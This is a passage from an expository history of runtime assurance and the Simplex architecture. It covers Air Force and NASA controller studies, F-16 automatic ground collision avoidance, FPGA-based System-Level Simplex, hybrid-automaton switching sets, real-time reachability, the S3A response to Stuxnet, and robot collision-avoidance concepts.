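| Total development cost | about 50% | about 100% |
| Cost of verification and validation | about 100% | about 150% |
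| Length of the critical path | about 50% | about 125% |

The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest finish date. Testing already accounted for more than a third of development costs, and Storm calculated that a full test set-up cost over $20 a minute to run.

Runtime monitoring was only one possible response. A follow-on programme led by Lockheed Martin ranked the available techniques by cost and benefit and tried model checking, in which a program searches all the states of a finite design for violations of stated properties. The trial used the logic that compares three redundant sensors and rejects faulty ones. Model checking took 40 percent of the effort and found 12 errors, while testing took 60 percent and found none. Storm cautioned that the testing had not been comprehensive and that three of the errors concerned requirements the demonstration system did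 not implement. Model checking suits finite logic like this better than it suits a neural network, but the decision module of a runtime assurance system is often finite logic too, so model checking and runtime assurance can complement each other.

One link to Simplex was Bruce Krogh of Carnegie Mellon, who co-wrote the 1998 Simplex papers with Seto and Sha and the 2005 paper with Tallant. Ward's 2005 slides list Vincent Crum of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who also co-wrote the 2005 paper, as a government contract monitor. In a 2014 poster, Barron Associates wrote that its approach "started with Simplex Framework" and named Sha, Krogh and Seto. According to the poster, the company's main addition was to allow several recovery actions and several transition controllers, which bring the aircraft safely from wherever the complex controller left it to a state the backup can handle.

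John Schierman, who led that project at Barron Associates, later joined the Air Force Research Laboratory. He told AFMC Command News, an Air Force outlet, that he had spent about 20 years as a contractor, working mostly on runtime assurance.

### The 2013 definition and its four questions

By 2013 the Air Force was interested in more than flight control. Clark and colleagues defined run time assurance as the ability to keep a system safe when some of its parts are not reliable enough, or not verified enough, to meet current standards. Like Simplex, it relies on a safe fallback, possibly with reduced performance.

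The definition does not mention controllers, so it also covers mission planners and other decision-making software. Clark and colleagues listed several problems they thought engineers could solve only during operation, including unexpected interactions between vehicles and battle-management decisions that affect flight safety. They also suggested uses in driverless cars, medical devices that adapt to a patient, and small local power grids.

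They organised the study around four questions, which they put to specialists in control and computer science:

1. What algorithms can guarantee safe bounds?
2. How can engineers turn such an algorithm into one that runs during operation and switches safely?
3. How can they make sure that every program still meets its deadlines?
4. How can models and simulation speed up development?

The example for the first question is two aircraft that must stay at least 5 miles apart. One flies straight, and the other can turn left or right by a fixed angle, fly parallel to its old course and then turn back. An analysis program works backwards from the forbidden circle, where the aircraft are less than 5 miles apart, to find the relative positions from which each choice leads to a conflict. From some positions the second aircraft is safe only if it turns left, and from others only if it turns right. From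 a third set no available manoeuvre prevents a conflict, so a monitor has to act before the aircraft reach those positions.

No algorithm can correctly determine, in every case, whether a system that combines continuous motion with discrete modes can reach an unsafe region. The problem is undecidable even for a simple class of systems whose variables change at only two constant rates. Engineers therefore use approximations that may wrongly reject a safe design but never accept an unsafe one. The ellipsoids used in the late 1990s were similarly conservative.

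The second and third questions involve a trade-off, because a more exact boundary takes longer to calculate and a late answer may be useless. Clark and colleagues wanted a general monitor that engineers could verify once and reuse, but each aircraft would have its own timing requirements. For example, a monitor in a protected partition of the computer has to receive its data as messages, which take time and add traffic to the data bus. Triplicate flight computers also have to stay coordinated. More than a decade after the first Air Force contract, Clark and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet built a common framework that engineers could implement for autonomous vehicles.

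### NASA's engine control study

NASA and Barron Associates tried the method on a jet engine in 2014. Wong, Schierman and colleagues explain in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms* why an engine might need a complex controller. No sensor can measure thrust in flight, so conventional controllers regulate a related quantity, such as the ratio of two pressures in the engine. They also accelerate every engine cautiously enough to suit a worn-out one. NASA's advanced controller used a Kalman filter to estimate thrust and how close the compressor was to stalling, so it could run a newer engine closer to its real limits.

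The backup was a traditional pressure-ratio controller. The monitor switched to it if the engine crossed any of several fixed limits, such as a fan speed of 4,200 revolutions per minute or a high-pressure compressor stall margin of 15 percent. It also switched if any of six sensor readings differed from the filter's predictions by more than 1 percent. These differences are called residuals, and checking them is analytic redundancy in the older sense used in fault detection.

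The team ran all its tests in simulation. In one, the fan-speed sensor began reading 500 revolutions per minute too low during cruise. When the monitor checked only the fixed limits, the stall-margin estimate soon crossed its limit and the backup took over. The team had allowed the advanced controller to return after one second without a violation, so control kept switching between the two for most of the run and the fan speed oscillated. When the monitor also checked the residuals, it kept the backup in control for most of the run, and the advanced controller returned only twice.

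Wong and colleagues also introduced programming errors by gradually reversing a sign inside the filter. The residuals quickly passed 1 percent and the backup took over. Without the monitor, one of these errors made the engine swing between its minimum and maximum fuel limits about every ten seconds in cruise. The same error during take-off raised the compressor's discharge pressure to its limit but caused no such swings, so a test in one flight condition may reveal little about another.

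The results are encouraging but limited. The coding errors were deliberately obvious, and in one take-off run the monitor raised two false alarms before any error was present. The engine also already had protection logic that overrode the fuel command at slightly wider limits, so in these tests the new monitor mostly prevented rough interventions by that logic. For take-off, the team opened the throttle over five seconds, because opening it in the usual fraction of a second always triggered the older protection.

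The fixed limits were also cruder than the SEI's safety regions, because they treated each variable separately and ignored how fast it was changing. Heavy rotors keep spinning after a controller cuts the fuel, and in many runs the engine overshot a limit after the backup had taken over. Wong and colleagues thought simple limits would make the monitor easy to certify, and they left limits that combine several variables for future work.

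### Automatic ground collision avoidance

While these projects stayed mostly in simulation, the Air Force fitted its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which did much the same job for human pilots. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) class it as run time assurance with the pilot in place of the complex controller. The system developed separately, with pilot studies dating back to 1995, and entered service in autumn 2014.

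The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, rather than storing a safety region. It compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the two meet, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It gives control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

A simplified calculation shows what the prediction involves. At a constant speed v, an aircraft diving at an angle γ below the horizon and pulling n times its weight in lift loses a height of

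(v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

before it is level, where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 900 feet per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 1,800 feet. In a 60-degree dive it takes about 3,000 feet. If the aircraft is banked or upside down, it must first roll level, and every second of rolling costs another 640 feet in the shallower dive and 780 in the steeper one.

Simulating one manoeuvre is much easier than finding every recoverable state in advance, and the same method works over new terrain with only a change of map. It is also easier to verify than a system that computes a new escape each time. A single fixed manoeuvre will sometimes miss a better way out, such as a turn down a valley. But pilots were already trained to recover with a roll and a pull, and Hobbs and colleagues report that they viewed the system favourably because the manoeuvre was familiar.

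The designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not activate during aerial refuelling or when a supporting component has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. To avoid interfering, it must not activate during landings, and the pilot can turn it off.

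Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, so an overcautious system would interrupt them constantly. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. In the 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different speeds and angles and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that an activation was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the recovery would just scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. For very low flying, the pilot can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

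The system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force released a video that September. The recovery is much stronger evidence than a simulation that automatic recovery can work in service, although one save cannot establish how often the system fails.

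The two lines of work have since converged. Aviation Today (2017) describes a demonstration in which an experimental F-16 autonomously flew in formation, carried out a ground attack and rejoined its leader while linked to Lockheed Martin's automatic collision avoidance system. ASTM's *F3269-21* (2021), a standard for unmanned aircraft, uses ground collision avoidance as its first example of run time assurance.

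The fallback has to be much more reliable, though, when unverified software replaces the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98 percent reliable. Suppose it works in 98 of every 100 emergencies. If a pilot gets into such an emergency once in 100,000 flight hours, the aircraft will crash about once in 5 million hours. If unverified software does so once in 100 hours, the aircraft will crash about once in 5,000 hours. Turning the system off when a component fails is also sensible with a competent pilot on board, but with unverified software flying, the aircraft would have no fallback.

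## 2007 to 2014: separate hardware and automatically generated sandboxes

In many early Simplex systems, the fallback controller ran on the same computer as the unverified one, so a fault in that computer could disable both. Designing the switching condition also required specialist knowledge, because engineers had to find a suitable Lyapunov function for each new plant. Researchers at the University of Illinois, where Sha now taught, worked on both problems by moving the trusted parts to a separate chip and developing ways for software to calculate the switching condition.

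The wrapper that results is called a controller sandbox. Computer security researchers were already using the word "sandbox" for a different kind of restriction.

### Sandboxes for software and for controllers

In the early 1990s, software companies often let other firms write extensions for their programs. A bug in an extension to the publishing program Quark XPress, for example, could corrupt Quark's own data, and users blamed Quark because they could not tell whose code had failed. An operating system can prevent such damage by giving each module a separate address space, as the first Simplex did. But a call from one address space to another often took 100 to 1,000 times as long as an ordinary procedure call.

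Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, presented a method with less overhead. All modules share one address space, but each untrusted module gets its own regions for code and data. Every address in a region starts with the same bits. Before any instruction that might write or jump outside the module's regions, a tool inserts two instructions that replace the first bits of the target address with the correct region's bits. Wahbe and colleagues called this step sandboxing.

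Suppose, using decimal digits instead of bits, that a module is assigned addresses 5000 to 5999 and a bug makes it write to address 8342. The inserted code changes the 8 to a 5, so the write goes to 5342 instead. This may corrupt the module's own data, and nothing reports the error, but data outside its range is unchanged.

The module cannot escape by jumping past the inserted instructions, because only the inserted code may change the register that holds the write's address. A module could still call the operating system to delete files that other modules need, so Wahbe and colleagues sent such calls through trusted code that allowed or refused them. On two types of computer, sandboxing slowed the untrusted code by about 4 percent on average, and a call between modules took about a microsecond. *Native Client*, Google's later sandbox for running untrusted machine code in a web browser, also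 uses software fault isolation.

Restricting which memory addresses a program can access protects the computer but not the plant. A program with permission to command a motor can still drive a vehicle into a wall without touching a forbidden address. A controller sandbox instead restricts the states the plant may enter. The untrusted program may issue any command, as long as the safety controller could still keep the plant safe afterwards.

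*Sandboxing Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bak, Manamcheri and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that software written in the usual way probably contains bugs, and that verifying all of it is often impractical, for example because a company has outsourced some of the work. A controller sandbox still needs memory protection, as the first Simplex did.

### System-Level Simplex

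The 1995 design relied on the operating system to keep the two controllers apart on a single computer. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) pointed out that this left the plant exposed to errors in the operating system, the microprocessor and the middleware (software that carries messages between programs).

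For example, a bug in the scheduler could stop the safety controller from getting any processor time. A faulty device driver could crash the machine and stop both controllers. An attacker with administrator privileges could switch the safety controller off. Proving that the safety controller's own code is correct does not help in any of these cases.

System-Level Simplex moves the safety controller and the decision module to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after it has left the factory. The complex controller stays on the ordinary computer. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, describe a pendulum prototype that divides the work this way. In each control cycle:

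1. The FPGA reads the sensors and copies the readings into memory that the main computer can also reach.
2. The complex controller, on the main computer, calculates a command and writes it to that memory.
3. The safety controller, on the FPGA, calculates its own command.
4. The decision module checks the state of the plant, chooses one of the commands and sends it to the motor.

If the main computer freezes, its last command stays in the shared memory. The decision module keeps checking the plant, and the safety controller takes over when the state reaches the switching border. The main computer has no other route to the motor, so even an administrator on that machine cannot bypass the check.

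Splitting a system between two pieces of hardware makes new mistakes possible, because the parts have to agree on what they exchange and when. Bak and colleagues reduced the handwritten work with tools that automatically built and checked a description of the system in AADL, a language for specifying architectures, and generated the hardware code.

In tests on an inverted pendulum, the design withstood deliberately caused faults in both the controller software and the operating system. The SEI's demonstration had needed three computers to cover faults in system software.

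The other case study was a cardiac pacemaker, for which Bak and colleagues compared the new safety guarantees with those of an earlier generation of pacemaker. A pacemaker suits Simplex because its essential service is easy to state. The device must deliver a pulse if the heart has not beaten within a set time, and it must not pace the heart too fast. A more complicated program can adjust the rate to the patient's activity, and the patient will survive if it fails.

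Separate chips can still fail together if they share a power supply, and both controllers need the same motor and often the same sensors. The circuits on the FPGA can also contain mistakes. Mohan and colleagues acknowledged that the design might seem only to move the problem from one computer to another. They answered that the trusted chip only has to keep the plant safe, so engineers can leave it unchanged while they improve the complex controller.

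The chip also limits what the safety controller can calculate. FPGAs often lack floating-point units because these take up a lot of space. Mohan and colleagues expected a finished product to use either a trusted microcontroller that supported the arithmetic the safety controller needed, or a custom chip that nobody could reconfigure.

Another weakness of ordinary computers as control hardware is that their timing is hard to predict. In *Verifiable COTS-based cyber-physical systems*, Bak (2013) developed ways to reduce the delays caused by processor cores and peripherals competing for the same memory. A late command does not endanger a plant with a separate safety chip, but frequent delays would leave the safety controller in charge much of the time.

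### Hybrid automata

Moving the decision module to another chip does not improve its switching condition. The ellipsoid method from the late 1990s starts from a single set of linear equations, which cannot accurately describe many machines. For example, a braking vehicle slows steadily until it stops and then stays still, but under the equation "acceleration = −5" it would start moving backwards.

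A hybrid automaton is a model that combines continuous motion with sudden changes of behaviour. It consists of:

- a finite set of modes, such as braking and stopped
- continuous variables, such as position and speed
- a rule for each mode that says how fast the variables can change
- a condition for each mode, called an invariant, that must hold for as long as the system stays in it
- transitions between modes, each with a guard (the condition under which it can happen) and possibly a reset that changes the variables
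- a set of starting states.

Suppose a vehicle moves in a straight line towards a wall 10 metres from its starting point, and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². Its position is x and its speed is v. The safety controller brakes as hard as it can. In braking mode, x changes at the rate v, v changes at the rate −5, and the invariant is v ≥ 0. When v reaches zero, the vehicle switches to stopped mode, in which neither variable changes.

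The complex controller needs a different rule because nobody has verified what it will do. In its mode, v can change at any rate between −5 and 5. This range covers a neural network, an outsourced program or a malicious one, because none of them can make the engine or the brakes stronger. Engineers therefore don't have to model the complex controller's code, but they do have to assume that it might issue the worst possible command at any time.

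### The switching set

With such a model, engineers can work out when the safety controller must take over by calculating backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Find every state from which the plant could reach an unsafe state even with the safety controller driving. These are the unrecoverable states.
2. Find every state from which some permitted command could take the plant into an unrecoverable state within one decision period. These states, together with the unrecoverable ones, form the switching set.

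Both calculations produce backward reachable sets. The complex controller may drive only while the state is outside the switching set.

This is safe because any command the complex controller issues while the state is outside the switching set leaves the plant recoverable at the next decision. If the state is then inside the switching set, the safety controller takes over and, by the definition of recoverable, keeps the plant from ever reaching an unsafe state.

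For the vehicle, the unsafe states are those at or beyond the wall. Braking from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so at 8 metres per second the vehicle needs 6.4 metres to stop. At that speed, it is unrecoverable if it is more than 3.6 metres from its starting point.

Suppose the decision module acts every 0.1 seconds. The worst command is full acceleration. In 0.1 seconds the vehicle would travel 0.825 metres and reach 8.5 metres per second. It would then need another 7.225 metres to stop, for a total of 8.05 metres, so the safety controller must take over if the vehicle is beyond 1.95 metres.

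The gap between the two borders is 2vT + aT², where T is the decision period and a is the acceleration limit. A faster decision module narrows it considerably:

| Speed (m/s) | Unrecoverable beyond (m) | Take over beyond, deciding every 0.1 s (m) | Take over beyond, deciding every 0.01 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.15 | 9.56 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 7.55 | 8.32 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 5.15 | 6.28 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 1.95 | 3.44 |

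The border on a graph of speed against position is a parabola, which a reachability calculation can follow more closely than an ellipse can.

The same calculation can account for measurement errors. If the position could be wrong by 0.2 metres and the speed by 0.1 metres per second, engineers have to assume the vehicle is that much closer and faster than measured. With a period of 0.1 seconds, a measured speed of 8 metres per second then requires a takeover beyond 1.57 metres.

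### Undecidability and overapproximation

A simple formula gives the vehicle's stopping distance, but most plants have no such formula. Clark and colleagues noted in their Air Force study that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe region. This is because a hybrid automaton can simulate a computer program.

Suppose a program keeps a count n, and the automaton stores it by setting a variable x to 1/2ⁿ. To add one to the count, the automaton lowers x to zero at 2 units per second while raising a second variable, y, from zero at 1 unit per second. When x reaches zero, y is half of x's original value, or 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Two counters of this kind and a finite set of modes are enough to imitate any program. An algorithm that could always determine whether an automaton reaches a given mode could therefore determine whether any program eventually stops,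 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Software can still calculate an overapproximation, a set that contains every unrecoverable state and possibly some recoverable ones. If the overapproximation places the vehicle's unrecoverable border half a metre too early at every speed, the safety controller takes over at 1.45 metres instead of 1.95. The vehicle brakes sooner than necessary but remains safe.

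An error in the other direction removes the guarantee. If the border is half a metre too late, the complex controller could still be in control at the 2.45-metre mark. If it then accelerated fully for 0.1 seconds, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 2.2 metres per second despite full braking.

Overapproximation is useful only while its errors remain small. They tend to accumulate as the calculation goes further back in time, and the overapproximated set may eventually cover nearly every state.

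### John Deere and the skid-steer vehicle

*Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions* (Bak, Greer and Mitra, 2010) avoids the need for a Lyapunov function by replacing the continuous model with a finite one. Each cell in the finite model represents a range of states, and an arrow connects one cell to another if the plant could move from some state in the first to some state in the second. A model checker, the same kind of tool that Lockheed Martin had tried on redundant sensors, then determines whether any path of arrows leads to an unsafe cell.

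If the cells are too large for the time step, the model checker can report a crash that could not happen. Suppose each cell for the vehicle covers a speed range of 1 metre per second, and each arrow represents 0.1 seconds of full braking. The speed drops by only 0.5 metres per second in that time, so a vehicle at 7.9 metres per second stays in the range from 7 to 8. The finite model therefore contains a false path on which the vehicle brakes forever without slowing down, and so crashes. If each arrow represents 0.2 seconds, the speed always drops into the next lower range and the false path disappears.

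Bak, Greer and Mitra worked with the tractor manufacturer John Deere on a decision module for an off-road vehicle. They formally verified that the module was correct and would respond in time. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak's master's thesis (2009), had combined this approach with separate hardware. Bak used model checking to help create and verify the decision logic, then generated the chip's code from that logic. This removed a step in which a programmer could have introduced errors while translating a correct design into code.

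In their 2011 sandboxing work, Bak and colleagues automated the derivation of a switching set from a hybrid automaton. They used their toolkit to generate a sandbox for a skid-steer vehicle, which turns by driving the wheels on its two sides at different speeds.

Steering of this kind is hard to describe with one set of linear equations. Suppose the wheels on the two sides are 1.5 metres apart and, for simplicity, do not slip. If one side moves at 2 metres per second and the other at 4, the vehicle's sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared. At 6 and 8, the vehicle turns at the same rate because the difference in speed is the same, but the sideways acceleration rises to 9.3, which could tip over a vehicle with a high centre of gravity. A linear model fitted at the lower speed would badly underestimate the effect of the same steering command at the higher one.

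Automatic generation makes the calculation easier and removes a source of human error, but it cannot correct a wrong model. Off-road vehicles are a hard case because the ground changes. If the vehicle in the wall example is on loose gravel and can slow by only 3 metres per second every second, a takeover at 1.95 metres comes too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 4 metres per second even though the sandbox is working as designed.

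Reachability calculations also become computationally demanding as the number of variables grows. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents barrier certificates as a more scalable alternative to the 2010 and 2011 methods. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level separates safe states from unsafe ones. The plant provably cannot cross that level while the safety controller is in control. Engineers can check this without tracing the plant's motion through time, and can derive the switching condition from the certificate automatically.

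### Calculating reachable sets during operation

Storing a switching set calculated in advance can take a lot of memory. In an example given by Bak and colleagues, a reachability tool needed 3 megabytes to describe ten short time steps of a biological model with nine variables.

In a design proposed in 2014, the decision module calculates only what it needs at the time. In each period, it works out where the complex controller's command would take the plant, then which states the plant could pass through if the safety controller took over from there. It accepts the command if none of these states violates a limit and the plant is certain to end up inside the ellipsoid from the older method.

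The plant may leave the ellipsoid temporarily, which the older method never allowed. Once the plant is back inside, the existing proof covers everything afterwards, so the calculation only has to cover a short time ahead. Bak, Johnson and colleagues proved that the combination is safe in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2015). The combination also let the complex controller run in much more of the pendulum's state space than the ellipsoid alone allowed.

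The vehicle example shows how such a calculation can meet a deadline. Suppose the vehicle is at 2.4 metres, travelling at 8 metres per second, and the complex controller's next command is to coast. The switching set does not allow this, because it is based on the worst possible command and so requires a takeover beyond 1.95 metres. But coasting for 0.1 seconds would bring the vehicle only to 3.2 metres, and full braking from there would stop it at 9.6 metres.

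To check this without the formula, a computer could divide the braking time into equal steps and assume that the vehicle keeps its initial speed throughout each one. This always overestimates the distance, but shorter steps bring it closer to the truth:

| Length of each step (s) | Calculated stopping position (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 |

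Only the last calculation shows that the vehicle stops short of the wall. If the computer runs out of time before finishing it, the decision module must reject the command. The vehicle then brakes unnecessarily, but a slow computer never makes it unsafe.

Bak and colleagues' method works similarly for several variables at once. The computer tracks a box that contains every state the plant could be in. Engineers supply a function that gives the minimum and maximum rates of change for each variable within a given box. The computer moves the faces of the box as far as these rates allow in a short time step, and repeats this until it has covered the required time. It then halves the step length and starts again, continuing until the deadline arrives.

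Boxes are quick to calculate but imprecise over long periods. If the plant's motion rotates the set of possible states, the box has to grow to contain the tilted shape, and the excess carries over into the next step. Bak and colleagues accepted this imprecision because they only had to predict the plant's states until it was back in the ellipsoid.

By then Bak had joined the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the 2014 presentation used the Air Force's term, run-time assurance, for sandboxing untrusted controllers. The two communities were reading each other's work. The presentation's method of simulating a grid of states came from a 2010 paper co-written by John Schierman, who led the Barron Associates project.

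*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), a longer version of the work, reports that the calculation also ran on ARM processors and small Atmel AVR microcontrollers. This was the first time anyone had calculated the reachable states of a hybrid system in real time on embedded hardware. Running on embedded hardware matters because a decision module that needs a desktop computer would be of little use in most vehicles.

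Other researchers have since applied the idea to small self-driving cars. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the safety controller takes over if the states a car could reach overlap with an obstacle or with the states an opposing car could reach. The paper compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The 2014 method covered only one hybrid automaton at a time. *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), a University of Texas at Arlington report to the Air Force, discusses what changes when there are many automata. Each drone in a swarm could have its own fallback controller, but it is not obvious what happens if all the drones switch to their fallbacks at once, or what a fallback for the whole swarm would be. The SEI's two pendulums carrying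 a rod had raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

Computation time remains an obstacle even for single vehicles. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a choice between calculating the safe set during operation, which risks missed deadlines on embedded computers, and storing a fixed one, which needs little computation but keeps the complex controller out of states where it could safely run.

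### Stuxnet and S3A

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, created another use for the separate safety chip. Stuxnet infected Siemens industrial control systems and reprogrammed the small computers that controlled their motors. In one case it repeatedly drove a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2 hertz, then 1,604 hertz, all outside the normal range of 807 to 1,210 hertz. It also hid the changes, so the system appeared to operators to be running normally.

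Mohan and colleagues responded with the Secure System Simplex Architecture, or S3A. They assumed malware had already taken over the complex controller, and they used System-Level Simplex to keep it from damaging the plant. The decision module checks the plant in the same way whether a command comes from a bug or an attacker. Because the sensors connect to the trusted chip first, malware on the main computer cannot falsify the readings the decision module uses.

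S3A also tries to detect an intrusion before it affects the plant. Control programs tend to repeat the same simple calculation, so they take almost the same time in every cycle. The trusted chip monitors that timing. If the timing departs from the expected pattern, the safety controller takes over, even if the plant is still in a safe state.

In the pendulum prototype, the chip could detect a timing anomaly within 5.7 microseconds. Mohan and colleagues compared this with a version that monitored only the plant. They took control of the system and applied the maximum voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest. The plant-only version needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react.

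The comparison supports using the timing check as an early warning, but the test conditions favoured it. The "malware" was a harmless loop of extra arithmetic, and the team had disabled interrupts and turned off a neighbouring processor core to keep the timing regular. An intruder could more easily go unnoticed in a program whose running time varies widely. The plant check does not depend on these conditions, so S3A's claim to keep the plant safe rests on the older Simplex mechanism.

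Timing checks also conflict with the original purpose of Simplex. The SEI had wanted engineers to replace control programs easily and often, while S3A assumes that they update the system rarely and never remotely. A new version of the complex controller may have a different running time, so engineers would have to measure it and change the expected pattern on the trusted chip. Mohan and colleagues thought they could restrict such changes so that nobody making them could alter the safety controller or the decision module.

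S3A cannot be added to a system that has no place for a decision module between the controller and the plant. It also protects only against dangers that its designers have listed. Mohan and colleagues pointed out that the decision module would have passed Stuxnet's damaging commands to the motors if it did not monitor their speed.

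## 2007 to 2018: adapting the fallback controller to robots and drones

Researchers tested most of the early designs on an inverted pendulum, which has one upright position to return to, a track of fixed length and no obstacles. A mobile robot is harder to protect because its unsafe states depend on where the obstacles are, which its sensors can measure only with limited accuracy. Some obstacles are people or other robots, which may change direction at any moment. Stopping is a natural fallback for a wheeled robot, but it is unsafe on a level crossing, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight.

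Test driving, like test flying, is poor at finding rare faults. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) describe a defect in Alice, an autonomous Ford that competed in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge. The defect compromised the car's safety but first appeared during the competition, after more than 300 miles of test driving.

### The dynamic window

Roboticists already had their own way to ensure that a robot could always stop. In *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996), a robot chooses a new combination of forward speed and turning rate at every step, and each combination would move it along a different arc. The robot considers only the combinations that its motors can reach before the next step (the dynamic window) and discards any from which it could not stop before hitting something on the arc. From the rest,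 it picks the one that scores best on progress towards the goal, speed and distance to the next obstacle.

Suppose a robot is moving at 0.8 metres per second, can speed up or brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and chooses a new arc and speed every 0.2 seconds. Its next speed must be between 0.7 and 0.9 metres per second. If an arc is clear for 0.7 metres, the highest speed from which the robot can stop in time is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.7), or 0.84 metres per second, ignoring the distance it covers during the step. It can take this arc at any speed from 0.7 to 0.84 metres per second. If another arc is clear for only 0.45 metres, the limit is 0.67 metres per second. The robot cannot slow down that much in one step, so it rules out that arc.

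A journal version, *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (1997), reports that the method safely controlled the robot RHINO among people at up to 95 centimetres per second.

The stopping test resembles a Simplex decision module with full braking as the safety controller. The main difference is that the dynamic window approach has no separate, unverified controller. One program proposes the commands, checks them and chooses among them, so a bug can affect the check as well as the choice. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, called the dynamic window approach safe by construction but noted that one can construct cases in which the robot never reaches its goal.

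### Inevitable collision states

The stopping test treats every obstacle as stationary. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) shows why this matters, using a robot that moves along a straight line. A robot with speed v and maximum braking a needs v²/2a metres to stop. If an object is coming towards it at speed w and will not slow down, the robot has to reverse until it is retreating as fast as the object is advancing, which requires (v + w)²/2a metres. With both speeds at 1 metre per second and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to avoid a wall but 4 metres to avoid the oncoming object. If there is also a wall behind the robot, the object will eventually hit it however far away the object starts.

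Fraichard concluded that a robot has to consider its own dynamics and the future movements of other objects, and in general has to look ahead without a time limit. If nothing else moves, looking ahead as far as the robot's stopping time is enough. But a collision with a moving object may become unavoidable long before it happens.

None of the working robots that Fraichard reviewed met all these conditions. Rackham, a guide at a space museum in Toulouse, treated moving people as stationary. So did the museum and exhibition guides Rhino, Minerva and Robox, which used the dynamic window approach. MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the main railway station in Ulm, predicted people's movements but ignored any collision more than a set time ahead.

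These robots had nevertheless worked in crowds for long periods without any noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectured that the people had avoided the robots, and that the same robots might have collided with blind people. If he was right, a collision-free record in public is weak evidence that a robot is safe, because it partly reflects the care taken by the people around it.

Fraichard's answer was the inevitable collision state, a state from which the robot will eventually hit something no matter what it does. He and Hajime Asama had introduced the concept in *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?*, a 2003 conference paper. A 2004 journal article, *Inevitable collision states*, proposed it for both navigation and motion planning.

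Unrecoverable states in Simplex are similar to inevitable collision states, but they depend on the particular safety controller. A robot that is too close to a post to stop may still be able to steer around it. Its state is then unrecoverable for a safety controller that only brakes, but it is not an inevitable collision state. Forbidding only inevitable collision states would give the complex controller more freedom. But the robot would have to find the escape route in time and predict how everything around it will move indefinitely far into the future.

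Since nobody can predict a crowd that far ahead, roboticists often settle for passive safety, meaning that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) uses this standard when pedestrians do not behave as the robot expects. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) returns to the unlimited horizon and defines the set of accelerations that would lead a robot into an obstacle at any future time. The definition requires the obstacle's own acceleration, which a robot can only guess if the obstacle is a person.

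Robotics and Simplex researchers seem to have arrived at these ideas separately. Fox and colleagues derived the dynamic window directly from the robot's motion, and the methods that Fraichard compared all came from robotics. The RSimplex article, which Sha co-wrote in 2018, cites neither the dynamic window nor inevitable collision states.

### Cars that stop when the camera loses them

Researchers at the University of Illinois brought Simplex to small vehicles. *The Simplex Reference Model* (Crenshaw, Gunter and colleagues, 2007) divides a control system into the plant and its surroundings, the machine that controls the plant, a model that estimates the plant's state, and the safety requirements. Treating state estimation as a separate part suited robots, whose positions are often hard to measure.

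In her 2008 thesis, Crenshaw also worked with Elsa Gunter to define "recoverable" for a plant whose surroundings can act. A state is recoverable if, for every input that could come next, the trusted controller has at least one command that keeps the plant safe, and the same is true after every later input. Linear temporal logic, which many model checkers use, cannot express this because it describes one sequence of events at a time, so they used a more powerful logic. They left it to specialists in each field to calculate which states are recoverable.

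Crenshaw applied the model to the small remote-controlled cars in the Illinois laboratory. Two ceiling cameras identified each car by six patches of coloured paper on its roof. The safety controller was a filter that replaced a car's commands with "stop". It was to take over whenever the vision system had not recently reported the car's position. A broken network connection would also interrupt these reports and so stop the car without any extra code.

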